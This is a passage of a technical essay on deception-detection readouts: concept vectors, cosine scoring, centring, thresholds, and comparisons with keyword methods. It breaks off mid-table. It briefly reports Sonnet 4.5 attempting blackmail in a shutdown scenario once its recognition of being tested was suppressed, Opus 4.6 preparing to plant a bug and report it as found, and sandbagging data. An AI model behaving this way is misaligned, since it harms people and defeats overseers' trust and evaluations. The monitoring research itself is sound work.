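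The evidence from inside activation oracles is stronger. Among copies that gave clues and had trained only on the word game, an oracle trained on the original model named the hidden word 94% of the time, while an oracle trained on a copy with the same hidden word named it only 35% of the time. A linear probe on late activations of such fine-tuned oracles still identified the word far more often than chance (20%), but the logit lens often ranked it poorly. Undoing the fine-tuning in the oracle's middle layers, especially 18 to 23, made the word more likely again, so the information was probably there but did not reach the output. A low score in vocabulary space is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

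### From a word to a thought

The J-lens always returns a list of words because its last step assigns probabilities only to the tokens in the vocabulary. It would return words even for an activation whose content had no name. Gurnee and colleagues say the model's "workspace", the information it can report and reason with, consists mainly of representations tied to words, but they acknowledge that this account may be incomplete.

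The researchers' alignment tests show how much a person has to interpret the words in the readout. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down that day. The readout included "leverage" and "scandal" as the model read about the affair. It also included "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, which the researchers took as a sign that the model had recognised the situation as staged.

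They tested this by removing the directions of 28 related tokens, including "simulation" and "mock", from the activations. The share of runs in which the model's reasoning included a statement that the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs. This is good evidence that these directions represented the model's recognition of the test and that this recognition affected its behavior.

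The word "fake" alone could not have established this, because it also ranked high in other situations. It did so when Claude Opus 4.5 read fabricated search results, and when Claude Opus 4.6, having failed to find a bug in some code, was about to insert one and report it as a discovery. The word accompanied recognition of a test, suspicion of a document and deception by the model, and the researchers had to read the transcripts to tell these apart. A deception readout with "fake" among its anchors would probably score high in all three cases, though the model is the deceiver only in the last.

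A list also leaves out how its words relate to each other. We can guess the connection between "spider", "legs" and "eight", an example from Gurnee and colleagues, but if a list contains "user", "model" and "trick", we can't tell who is tricking whom.

A word can also rank high for more mundane reasons. In the last few layers, the readout switches to the token the model is about to write. A word can also rank high simply because the prompt mentions the concept. In two of three kinds of task, naming a concept without any instruction to think about it put its word at the top of the list at least once in most trials. Telling the model not to think about the concept had about the same effect.

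Gurnee and colleagues also built a readout close to anchor averaging in this space, to detect when Opus 4.6 had recognised an evaluation. They took the mean log-probability that the J-lens gave to "fictional" and "simulation", subtracted the mean for 100 unrelated words such as "recipe" and "guitar", and averaged over the middle layers. The score separated positions that another method had flagged for such recognition from unflagged ones with an AUROC of 0.853. It also fell for all eleven sets of evaluations when the researchers rewrote the prompts to look more like real use.

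That AUROC is high for two words, but it measures agreement between two methods more than accuracy, because the flags came from natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions can be wrong. The researchers also warn that "fictional" may score high in a real conversation about works of fiction, the kind of mistake a keyword list makes.

### Concepts longer than one token

Gurnee and colleagues' main reservation about their J-lens is that each of its directions corresponds to a single token. "Blackmail" is more than one token in the model's vocabulary, so it appeared in the readout as "black". A concept with no short name may not appear at all. This is a problem for anchors such as "hid the truth", because averaging the vectors of the tokens ignores their order, so "black hole" and "hole black" would have the same vector.

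One of their remedies, the template lens, is a form of anchor averaging. A language model writes passages that lead up to a chosen word without using it. The researchers average the activations at the point where the word would come next, subtract the mean for other words, and correct for correlations between the activation's entries. The method takes a few hundred runs of the model per word, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

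*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) avoids most of this preparation. The first stage of its method, PROPOSE, takes high-ranking tokens from a lens and has the model complete them into phrases, so "black" can become "black hole". The second stage, SCORE, gives each phrase a vector and compares that vector with the activation under study.

1. Put the phrase into a fixed prompt that asks the model to remember it and continues with "The capital of France is Paris."
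2. Record the activations on the sentence about Paris, subtract the usual activation at each position, and take a weighted average.
3. If the activation under study comes from a different layer, use the two layers' Jacobians to find a vector there with nearly the same effect on the output.
4. Pass both through the lens, compare their directions, and rank the phrase alongside the vocabulary tokens.

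The fixed sentence about Paris serves the same purpose as the colon in Lindsey's recipe. To check that the vectors kept the meaning, Gong and colleagues split single-token words into two pieces, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". Out of 500 candidates, SCORE's vector for the two pieces was closest to the original word's J-lens vector in at least 98% of cases on all five models. Averaging the vectors of the pieces succeeded in at most 66.8% of cases.

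They then tested the whole method on 2,400 fill-in-the-blank prompts that hinted at a concept without naming it. A prompt counted as a success if the right phrase reached the top ten in at least one middle layer.

| Method | Success rate, average of five models |
|---|---|
| Template lens | 21.7% |
| Both stages, with the J-lens | 36.6% |
| Both stages, with the R-lens (another token-level lens) | 54.5% |

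Most of the failures came from PROPOSE. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates themselves, SCORE put it in the top ten for 80.2% to 98.8% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. This result matters more for anchor phrases, because someone looking for deception already has the phrases. But many of the targets were names of things, like "black hole", and a statement like "the speaker is hiding something" is probably harder to capture.

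### Choosing anchor tokens from data

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled examples to pick the anchors. Its method, VERITAS, is meant to detect unfaithful reasoning, where the steps a model writes down don't reflect how it reached its answer. VERITAS starts with pairs of faithful and unfaithful reasoning about the same question and divides each piece of reasoning into consecutive phases.

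For every combination of layer ℓ and phase p, they subtract the mean activation of the unfaithful examples from that of the faithful ones. This gives a contrast direction Δ, and they score each token w by its cosine with it:

s(ℓ, p, w) = cos(v_w, Δ_ℓ,p)

Here v_w is the token's J-lens vector at that layer. The tokens with the highest positive scores become the anchors for that layer and phase. For a new piece of reasoning, VERITAS computes the cosine between its activations and the anchors' vectors. A trained logistic regression, which is a linear probe on these cosines, then gives the verdict.

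The figures below are balanced accuracies averaged over five datasets. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | VERITAS | Strongest alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.749 | 0.655 (a method that traces the answer through the reasoning) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.737 | 0.644 (a linear probe on the last token of the reasoning) |

This is a clear improvement on average, but not on every measure. On the BonaFide dataset, a plain probe on Qwen3's activations at the middle token had an AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.883 for the full version of VERITAS.

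Wang and colleagues also grouped the selected words by their role in reasoning. Anchors on the faithful side mostly referred to the context of the question, with more words about checking in later phases. The words they picked in the same way for the unfaithful side were mostly about explanation and reporting. A person writing anchors for this concept might have started with "honest" and "misleading" and missed these words. But words about checking may also reflect a careful style of reasoning, and a model could write in that style while hiding what decided its answer.

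### From text back to activations

A natural language autoencoder avoids single tokens altogether. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. The verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. The reconstructor receives only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average squared error between the two:

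error = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

By the end of training, the descriptions let the reconstructor recover 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

The reconstructor, the half that is useful for anchor phrases, is a copy of the model cut off at the layer of interest, with a learned adjustment to its last activation. Given "the writer is lying to the auditor", it predicts the activation that the sentence describes, whereas an ordinary model's activation represents reading the sentence. In principle, a researcher could use this to write separate anchors for a text about lying and for a model that is about to lie.

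Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether such vectors affect the model. Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit-related words in the description to mouse-related ones ("habit" to "house", "carrots" to "cheese"), reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, though some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The reconstructed direction was clearly related to the plan, but they used it to change an output and did not score new text with it.

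The training objective does not require the descriptions to be true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that they often get the theme right and the details wrong. For example, a description of a text about a dynasty might name a king who isn't in the text. The reconstructor has also learned from descriptions in one style, short paragraphs with topic headings, so a bare phrase such as "she hid the truth" may give an unreliable vector. Editing an existing description, as in the rabbit experiment, is probably safer, because the style shared by the original and edited versions mostly cancels.

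## Scoring by cosine similarity

Each token of a new text gets the score cos(h, c), where h is the token's activation and c is the concept direction. The square of this cosine is the share of h's squared length that lies along c, so a cosine of 0.6 means 36% and a cosine of 0.1 means 1%.

Dividing by length therefore keeps the concept's share of an activation and discards its absolute amount. Suppose an activation has 3 units along the deception direction and 4 units of other content perpendicular to it. Its length is 5, so its cosine is 0.6. If the other content grows to 10 units, perhaps because the sentence is also about tax law, the length rises to 10.4 and the cosine falls to 0.29. The dot product with the unit vector ĉ is still 3.

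The dot product has the opposite weakness, because a very long activation vector can score high even if little of it concerns deception. Most layers of a language model also rescale an activation before using it, so its length affects their output less than its direction does. This is a reasonable argument for using cosine similarity, but it doesn't establish which values count as high.

### A component that every text shares

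Cosine similarity measures the angle between two vectors from the origin. If all of a model's activations lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, the angles between them are small whatever the texts are about.

In an invented example, every activation contains the shared component (10, 0, 0). The concept direction, built without subtracting a baseline, is (10, 2, 0.5). A related text has the activation (10, 2, 0), and an unrelated one has (10, 0, 2).

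- Related text: (100 + 4 + 0) / (10.21 × 10.20) = 0.999
- Unrelated text: (100 + 0 + 1) / (10.21 × 10.20) = 0.970

The shared component contributes 100 of the 104 in the first dot product and 100 of the 101 in the second. Subtracting it from all three vectors leaves (0, 2, 0.5), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2), and the scores become 0.970 for the related text and 0.243 for the unrelated text. Before the subtraction, the unrelated text scored 0.970.

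The usual method for anchor phrases subtracts a baseline from the direction but not from the new text's activation, which gives a third pair of scores.

| Vectors with the shared component removed | Related text | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.970 |
| Direction only | 0.190 | 0.048 |
| Direction and texts | 0.970 | 0.243 |

In the middle row, the shared component no longer adds to the dot product, but it still makes the text's activation vector longer, which lowers the cosine. A score of 0.190 can be a strong result under these conditions.

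Real models differ greatly in the size of this component. The resulting crowding of activations in one direction is called anisotropy. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) averaged the cosines between the activations of twenty neutral sentences, such as "Today is Tuesday", in each of twelve models. The average ranged from 0.491 in Mistral 7B Instruct to 0.997 in the base version of Gemma-3 1B. A raw cosine of 0.9 between two texts would therefore be unusually high in the Mistral model but below average in the Gemma model. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports averages of 0.86 to 0.99 for random pairs at the layers it studied.

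*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) describes two ways to measure it at a given layer. One is the mean cosine of many random pairs of texts. The other is the length of the average activation divided by the average length of the activations:

ratio = ‖mean of the activations‖ / mean of their lengths

A ratio near 1 means that one direction dominates, and a ratio near 0 means that the activations spread evenly. In the invented example, the two texts have a cosine of 0.96 and a ratio of 0.99.

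The remedy is centring, which means subtracting the average activation μ of many ordinary texts and scoring with cos(h − μ, c). The texts used to compute μ should resemble the ones under study. If μ comes from encyclopedia articles and the monitored texts are chats, the general difference between chats and articles affects every score. When the texts are of two kinds, the larger group can also dominate the average. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compared activations for images and sentences, and subtracted the midpoint between the two groups' means so that group size didn't matter. The same approach would work for chats and documents.

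Centring can greatly change the size of the scores without changing their order much. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) used models' behaviour to predict the cosines between the models' internal representations of words. Centring slightly raised the average share of variance explained at the best layer, from 0.665 to 0.691. A researcher who only wants to rank texts may therefore lose little by skipping it, but a fixed threshold such as 0.5 means very different things with and without centring.

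### Dominant dimensions and the first token

A single large entry can also mostly determine the cosine. Suppose two activations each have an entry of 100 in the same place and 1,000 other entries that are randomly 1 or −1. The large entries add 10,000 to the dot product, and the products of the other entries roughly cancel. Each vector's squared length is 11,000, so the cosine is about 0.91 even though the other 1,000 entries are unrelated.

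Language models do produce such entries, known as massive activations. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes them as outliers in the intermediate layers, often several orders of magnitude larger than usual. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a test of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on sixteen passages of 512 tokens. The largest entry was 17,536, on the first token at layer 8.

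These outliers often occur at the first token, largely regardless of its content. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that once a massive activation emerges, the token's vector keeps nearly the same direction and length whatever the input. That vector adds almost no information about the text, but it can dominate an average over tokens.

Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when comparing pairs of words. Averaging the activations of all the tokens gave a cosine of about 1.000 for essentially any pair, even a random one. Leaving out the first position solved it.

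We can see why from rough figures for Gemma 3 27B, where the first token's activation is about 20 times as long as the others. Suppose two inputs of three tokens each have the same first activation, of length 20, and their other activations have length 1 and are unrelated. The first token adds 400 to the dot product of the two sums, and each sum has a squared length of about 402. The cosine is therefore about 0.995, even though the words have nothing in common.

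Removing the first position didn't make the cosines follow meaning reliably. Cárdenas Piepereit tested 12 pairs of words linked by topic and 12 pairs of synonyms in four models. The topical pairs were more similar than chance at all five tested layers in two of the models. The synonyms were more similar than chance at all five layers in only one model, and in the other three they were no more similar than chance in the middle layers. At one layer of Phi-3-mini, the synonyms had an average similarity of 0.689, below the chance level of 0.805. Twelve pairs are too few to rule out a small effect, but this is some evidence that a plain cosine responds more to shared topics than to shared meaning.

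Centring removes a large entry that is the same in every text. If the entry varies for reasons unrelated to the concept, that variation remains. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation over ordinary texts would limit the influence of this variation, but could amplify entries that are mostly noise.

### Word frequency

An older problem concerns common words. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) studied BERT, a model that turns text into vectors but isn't designed to write it. They used pairs of sentences containing the same word, and experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both. They predicted "same meaning" when the cosine was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on the training examples.

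Among the tenth of examples with the most frequent words, people judged 54% to have the same meaning, while the figure from cosine similarity was only 25%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this happens because BERT's vectors for a frequent word are more spread out than those for a rare one. The effect remained after they accounted for how many meanings each word had. Adding word frequency to a linear model that predicts human similarity ratings raised the variance explained only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

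The evidence for this effect comes from BERT alone. If the effect also occurs in today's generative models, a deception readout could give lower scores to text with common words such as "lie" and "trick" than to text with rare ones such as "subterfuge". A researcher can check for this with control sentences that use equally common words.

### What counts as a high score

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Each activation in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, so the standard deviation should be about 0.014. By this measure, a cosine of 0.2 would be more than 14 standard deviations from zero and very unlikely to be due to chance.

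Concept directions, however, are far from random. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used Lindsey's one-word recipe to build vectors for 500 concepts in this model. Their pairwise cosines averaged 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281, about 20 times the standard deviation for random directions. Random directions would have cosines this spread out only in a space of about 13 dimensions. A cosine of 0.2 between two concept vectors is therefore only 0.6 standard deviations above the average.

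Part of this spread comes from content that groups of concepts share. One direction accounted for 18.4% of the variation among the 500 vectors. The researchers think it distinguishes factual content from uncertainty. Prompts about concrete objects scored high along it, and prompts about abstract concepts scored low. A direction for deception might therefore have a high cosine similarity with one for irony partly because both concepts are abstract.

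The fair comparison is with other concepts, built and scored in the same way. If their scores on a text have mean m and standard deviation s, the researcher can convert the cosine to

z = (cos − m) / s

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* uses a similar correction, dividing each cosine by the standard deviation of a baseline.

In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) used control concepts to set a threshold for GPT-J-6B, an older open model. They chose 30 concepts, such as happiness, jealousy and pride. For each concept, GPT-4o wrote 100 one-line stories in which Katherine's attitude to her colleague Alice showed the concept and 100 in which it showed the opposite. Repeating this for Alice's attitude to Katherine gave 60 directions in total. Each direction was the difference between the mean activations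 of the two sets of stories, averaged over all tokens and all 28 layers.

Debnath and colleagues took a cosine of 0.6 as the threshold for a strong relationship because a fifth of the pairs of these directions had cosines above it. They then compared the direction for trust with concepts from five theories of trust. Its cosine was 0.85 with competence and 0.92 with confidence.

A threshold from measured controls is better than a round number chosen in advance, but these controls include trust, confidence and cooperation, which are the kind of concepts under study and probably raise the threshold. Surprisingly, Katherine's willingness to take a risk for Alice had a cosine of −0.85 with her trust in Alice. Debnath and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't represent risk in the way the theory describes. The wording of the stories about risk could also explain the result, and the cosine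 can't distinguish between these explanations.

The 80th percentile would also be too lenient for monitoring. If 10 out of 1,000 texts are deceptive, a readout that flags a fifth of the honest ones would raise 198 false alarms, whereas a threshold at the 99th percentile would raise about 10. Estimating the 99th percentile takes hundreds of control texts, because only one in a hundred scores above it. The controls have to be texts because 0.6 is a cosine between two directions averaged from many stories, which doesn't show how high a single token would score.

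Another correction subtracts the similarity to a "null" vector, which represents a text with no concept in it. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use this to search for and label individual neurons, mostly in image models. They represent each neuron by the average vector of the images that activate it most, computed with CLIP, a model that puts images and text in one space. The score for a label such as "striped" is the label's cosine similarity to the neuron's vector minus the null vector's. For text, the null vector can come from the prompt template with the concept left blank. If no label scores above a threshold, the neuron stays unlabelled.

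In the invented example, if the null vector is (10, 0, 0), both texts have a cosine of 0.981 with it. Subtracting this from their raw scores gives 0.018 for the related text and −0.011 for the unrelated one. Zero is now a useful reference point, because a positive score means the text is closer to the concept than to an empty prompt. But the gap between the two scores is still 0.029, compared with 0.73 after centring, so null subtraction can't replace centring, at least when the shared component is this large.

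### From token scores to one score

A text of 40 tokens has 40 cosines, and the way a researcher combines them can change which texts score highest. Suppose one token in text A scores 0.50 and the other 39 each score 0.02, while every token in text B scores 0.05. Text B has the higher mean (0.050 versus 0.032), but text A has the higher maximum (0.50 versus 0.05).

The mean token score suits a concept that runs through a whole passage, but it can miss a single deceptive remark in a long document. The maximum will catch the remark, but one sensitive word is also enough to flag the text. The maximum also tends to rise with text length. If token scores on ordinary text vary independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest is about 0.09 on average in a text of 20 tokens and about 0.17 in a text of 2,000. A threshold for the maximum should therefore be set using control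 texts of similar length.

A researcher can also average the activations first and take a single cosine. Activations with larger norms then count for more, which is why the first token distorted the scores so much in Cárdenas Piepereit's early tests. Averaging the token cosines instead would have given the first token the same weight as any other.

An experiment with a linear probe for deception shows how much the choice of tokens can matter. A researcher trained the probe on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's activations from 287 role-play responses, some honest and some deceptive, and tested it on 912 answers to multiple-choice questions. The deceptive answers were cases of sandbagging, or deliberately answering badly to hide an ability. The probe received the average activation scaled to unit length, so it ignored the activation's magnitude, as cosine similarity does.

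The researcher compared averaging over the whole response with averaging over its last four tokens, using a separate probe for each. The researcher tested both methods on the original responses, and again after replacing each response with the fixed sentence "After considering the question, my answer is …", keeping the chosen answer and label the same.

| Tokens averaged | AUROC, original responses | AUROC, fixed sentence |
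|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 |

When the probe used the whole response, it ranked honest answers above deceptive ones most of the time, and the fixed sentence reduced the error. When it used only the last four tokens, it was slightly better than guessing on the original responses and worse than guessing with the fixed sentence. Testing only one version would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

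The researcher had chosen the four-token window on a different Llama model, so the result doesn't come from trying many windows on the same data. The result also held after a later correction to the format of the training responses. But the comparison changes both the probe and the pooling, and the final test covers only one replacement sentence and one model. The replacement sentence also removes the reasoning that made a response deceptive, so a low AUROC there isn't necessarily a failure to detect deception. The experiment is good evidence that a published AUROC is hard to interpret without knowing the pooling rule, but it doesn't show which rule is better.

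Averaging activations over an entire dataset gives one mean activation, or centroid. LeVi, David and Fomin, in *An Introspective Lens for Mining Reasoning Features in Language Models*, used similarity scores to choose among six candidate sets of training data. The cosine between centroids barely correlated with accuracy after training, with coefficients between 0.01 and 0.05. They then put the same instruction before every text and subtracted the activation without the instruction from the activation with it. By combining several similarity measures on these differences, they chose the best set 94.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

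Choosing training data is a different task from detecting a concept, and the successful method changed more than the subtraction. Still, the result suggests that a high cosine between two averages does not necessarily mean the texts are alike in the way that matters.

### A replication on Gemma 3 27B

In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models were told to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word. Their activations had a higher cosine similarity with the word's concept vector than when the models were told not to think about it. A researcher repeated this on Gemma 3 27B and found the same effect, but cosine similarity showed it much less clearly than two other readouts did.

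The experiment paired each of Lindsey's 50 concept words with each of his 50 sentences. For each of the 2,500 pairs, the model wrote the sentence once with an instruction to think about the word and once with an instruction not to. The researcher added a condition in which the prompt asked for the sentence and never mentioned the word. This condition took one run per sentence, bringing the total to 5,050 runs.

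The model miscopied the sentence in 712 "think" runs, mostly by inserting the word, but in only four "don't think" runs. In those four, the sentence already contained the word and the model avoided it, for example by changing "covered with snow" to "covered with white". The researcher excluded all these combinations, which left 1,784. This probably removed some cases where the word had the strongest influence, so it may have made the effect look smaller. The researcher also excluded the outsized first token from every measurement.

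The researcher built two sets of concept vectors. The first followed Lindsey's recipe, which reads the activation just before the model's reply. The second put the concept word into four short sentences, such as "She wrote an essay about {concept} for class", and read the activation at that word. Both methods subtracted the mean activation for 99 baseline words. The second set generally gave stronger effects, so the researcher used it for the main results.

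Vectors read at the word itself had higher cosines with text about the concept that didn't name it, while the first set had trouble telling such text from unrelated text. We might have expected vectors read at the word to be more keyword-like. The researcher was unsure how much this result proves about the vectors' validity, but it does suggest that a direction read at the keyword can detect more than the keyword.

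With the word "blood" and the sentence "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", the cosine at layer 41 of 62 was higher on nearly every token in the "think" condition than in the other two, which were almost identical. Many other combinations of word and sentence looked similar. The researcher then scored the same activations against the vectors for the 99 baseline words. The one-standard-deviation bands around these control scores overlapped almost completely across the three conditions and were far wider than the gap between "think" and "don't think".

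An observer could not have told from one cosine that the model was thinking about blood. The effect became clear only when the researcher subtracted the score for the same word and sentence in the run that never mentioned the word. This subtraction cancels whatever the sentence itself adds to the score. The average difference grew from about layer 30 and levelled off above layer 40. Someone monitoring real text can't make this comparison because they have no matching run without the concept.

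The effect also varied across tokens and was strongest on words such as "the", "of" and "in", which the concept word could plausibly follow, as in "They watched the …". The cosine may partly measure how likely the model is to output the concept word next, and averaging over the sentence dilutes these peaks.

The second readout used SAE latents. For each concept, the researcher selected up to five latents that responded more to the concept word than to the baseline words, excluding any that responded strongly to a separate set of control words. The selected latents were active in the "think" condition and almost never in the "don't think" condition. They separated the two conditions much more clearly than the cosine did, but the researcher checked only a few of the selections by hand and gave no summary figures.

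The third readout was a natural language autoencoder, which described the activation at every token for 8 concepts and 16 sentences. One description from the "blood" example included the phrases "literary meditation on blood and mortality" and "red blooms, a crimson stain". The autoencoder wrote "crimson stain" more often than "blood", so searching for the concept word would have missed many relevant descriptions. The researcher had GPT-4.1 score each description from 0 to 100 for how clearly it referred to the concept.

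| Prompt | Mean of the highest score in each run | Mean score per token |
|---|---|---|
| Told to think about the word | 91.4 | 54.4 |
| Told not to think about it | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| Word never mentioned | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The researcher concluded that the effect is large and that cosine similarity is the crudest of the three methods. That is probably right for this experiment, but the autoencoder result covers only 8 of the 50 concepts and depends on a language model's judgement.

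Cosine similarity may also work especially poorly on Gemma. Other researchers who repeated Lindsey's experiment on 14 open-weight models found that Gemma 3's massive activations made its cosines very noisy. Subtracting the mean activation over prompts that mentioned no concept word corrected this, and the other model families didn't need the correction. The same step might have narrowed the control bands in the 27B experiment, but it would not have removed the overlap between the concept vectors, which had a standard deviation of 0.281 in the same model.

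## How concept vectors compare with keyword matching on text

A keyword list and a concept vector can both score a text for deception. To decide whether the vector is worth the extra trouble, we need to ask separately whether it classifies texts better than keywords do and whether it reveals something the text doesn't contain, such as a plan the model hasn't written down. People often merge these two questions.

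When a model reads a finished text by someone else, its activations depend only on that text, any prompt around it, and what the model learned in training. High accuracy on such texts means the vector is a good classifier, but it can't show that the model was hiding anything.

### Four sentences

Suppose the keyword list is "lie, lied, lying, deceive, mislead", and compare it with an ideal vector that tracks meaning.

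| Sentence | Keyword list | Ideal vector |
|---|---|---|
| She lied to the bank about her income. | Flags it | Flags it |
| He wound back the mileage before the buyer arrived. | Misses it | Flags it |
| Nobody lied to the bank; the form had a typing error. | Flags it wrongly | Passes it |
| The bank opens at nine on Saturdays. | Passes it | Passes it |

Only the mileage sentence and the denial separate the two methods. If a test has 45 texts like "She lied to the bank", 45 like the one about opening hours, and five like each of the other two, the keyword list gets 90% right. With 25 of each, it gets 50%, which is no better than guessing. The result of comparing the methods therefore depends heavily on the mix of texts in the test.

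A real concept vector may also wrongly flag the denial, because the denial is about lying. Ignoring "lied" after "nobody" and adding "wound back" could improve the keyword list, but each rule covers only one phrasing.

### Inputs, costs and checking a hit

A bag-of-words classifier is a third option, between a handwritten list and a vector. It counts how often each word occurs and learns a weight for every word from labelled texts. It ignores word order, so "the bank lied to the client" and "the client lied to the bank" get the same score. But it is stronger than a handwritten list because it can learn that "invoice" often accompanies deception and "recipe" rarely does.

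| | Keyword list | Bag-of-words classifier | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The text | The text | Activations from a model that reads or writes the text |
| Preparation | A list of words | Labelled texts | Anchor phrases or labelled texts |
| Typical miss | The concept in other words | The concept in words that were rare in training | The concept in a form unlike the examples |
| Typical false alarm | Denials, quotations, other senses of a word | Texts that share vocabulary with the positives | Related topics, or anything else the examples share |
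| Running cost | Almost none | Almost none | A run of the model, unless it is already running |
| Checking a hit | Find the matched word | Find the words with the largest weights | Find the highest-scoring tokens and similar known texts |

Concept vectors add little computation when a company monitors its own model as the model generates text, because the company already has the activations. To search a million stored documents, it would have to run all of them through a model. Someone who can see only a closed model's output can't read that model's activations, but could run the output through an open model.

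A keyword hit takes seconds to check, but a cosine is harder to explain because the strongest effects can fall on words such as "the" and "of", as they did in the Gemma 3 27B replication. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Rumbelow, 2026) offers a partial remedy, a method that sorts a stream of activations into regions and stores one real activation for each region, along with the prompt that produced it. A person checking a hit can read that prompt but still has to work out what it has in common with the new text.

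### AxBench

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared vectors with word-based methods on 500 concepts. They took the concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE latents, such as "references to debugging processes and tools", and collected three kinds of text for each concept.

1. **Positives.** GPT-4o-mini answered randomly chosen instructions and worked the concept into its answers.
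2. **Ordinary negatives.** The model under study, a version of Google's Gemma 2, answered other instructions without being told about the concept.
3. **Hard negatives, for the test only.** GPT-4o-mini looked for words that were related to the concept but also had another meaning, and wrote texts that used the other meaning. For the concept of rivers, this might be a text about a bank that lends money.

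Each concept had 72 positive and 72 negative texts for training, and about half as many of each for testing. Wu and colleagues put the cost of 144 training examples at about $0.008 per concept.

One of their methods, the mean difference, is close to anchor averaging but uses 72 whole texts on each side instead of a few phrases, and a dot product instead of a cosine. The table gives the scores Rumbelow lists for the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B-it, at layer 20.

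| Method | What it reads | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Activations | 0.946 |
| Linear probe | Activations | 0.946 |
| Rumbelow's regions | Activations | 0.937 |
| Bag-of-words classifier | Text | 0.931 |
| Language model asked to rate the concept's presence | Text | 0.921 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled texts | Activations | 0.911 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | Activations | 0.755 |

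The highest score in this setting was 0.965, for a direction that Wu and colleagues trained both to detect the concept and to make the model write about it.

The mean difference has only a small advantage over the bag-of-words classifier here. Out of 1,000 random pairs of one positive and one negative text, it would rank about 54 the wrong way round, compared with 69 for bag-of-words. Across the four combinations of model and layer that Wu and colleagues tested, the gap ranged from 0.009 to 0.051, and the average scores were 0.942 for the mean difference and 0.914 for bag-of-words.

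Part of the reason is that bag-of-words exploits statistical biases in text written by language models, as Wu and colleagues note. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and Gemma wrote the ordinary negatives, so a classifier could partly succeed by distinguishing the two models' text. The vectors could benefit from this difference too, but the hard negatives limit the effect because GPT-4o-mini also wrote those.

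The concepts also suited word-based methods. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often concern individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas. One concept, "terms related to root in mathematical contexts", is nearly a keyword list. The hard negatives resemble the denial in the table of four sentences, but the procedure has no corresponding step for positives like the mileage sentence, which express a concept without its usual words. AxBench may therefore understate the advantage of vectors for a concept like deception. But that advantage may not be large, especially since classifiers that count short word sequences have matched probes in some safety tests.

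Deceptive texts are rare in practice, so a balanced test can be misleading. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3,600 extra negatives per concept, which left about 1% of the texts positive. The methods ranked in much the same order.

In the two SAE results, a latent chosen by its automatic description scored 0.755, while the latent that best separated the training texts scored 0.911. Many descriptions evidently didn't match what their latents detected. A vector named after its anchor phrases could be mislabeled in a similar way.

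Rumbelow's scoring method is the closest of these to the one used with anchor phrases. It centres the activations, takes their cosine with a region's direction, and uses the maximum over tokens. At the best setting, the mean of a region's activations scored 0.937, while the single stored activation scored 0.832. The mean also did better at the other four settings, by 0.016 to 0.073. This supports averaging several anchors over relying on one. But Rumbelow chose the region for each concept using 144 labelled texts, which someone with only anchor phrases would not have.

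### Environmental, social and governance content

AxBench used synthetic text, whereas the study by Hazenoot and colleagues used real sentences labelled by experts, 2,000 for each of the three topics. The dataset's creators picked 500 of these because they contained keywords for the topic, so the set includes some sentences that contain a keyword but are not about the topic. For example, a sentence with the word "green" could be about a traffic light.

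Their concept vectors come from labelled examples, not anchor phrases. An algorithm called a Recursive Feature Machine learns to predict the label from the activations of 1,000 sentences, then finds the directions that most affect its prediction. To score a new sentence, they take the cosine between its activations and the concept vector at each layer and average over the layers. They set the threshold on 500 other sentences and test on the last 500.

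They compared these vectors with linear probes and with several methods that read only the text:

- The dictionary method measures what share of a sentence's words are on a list of 16 terms, and learns a cut-off.
- TF-IDF is a refined bag-of-words method that counts single words and pairs of words and gives less weight to common ones.
- The embedding method trains a classifier on vectors from a separate model designed to represent text.

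The table shows accuracy in percent. Ranges cover the four language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B, Qwen-3-14B and Gemma-4-31B-it). The top row is the accuracy of a classifier that labels every sentence negative.

| Method | Environmental | Social | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | 67.1 | 59.8 | 73.1 |
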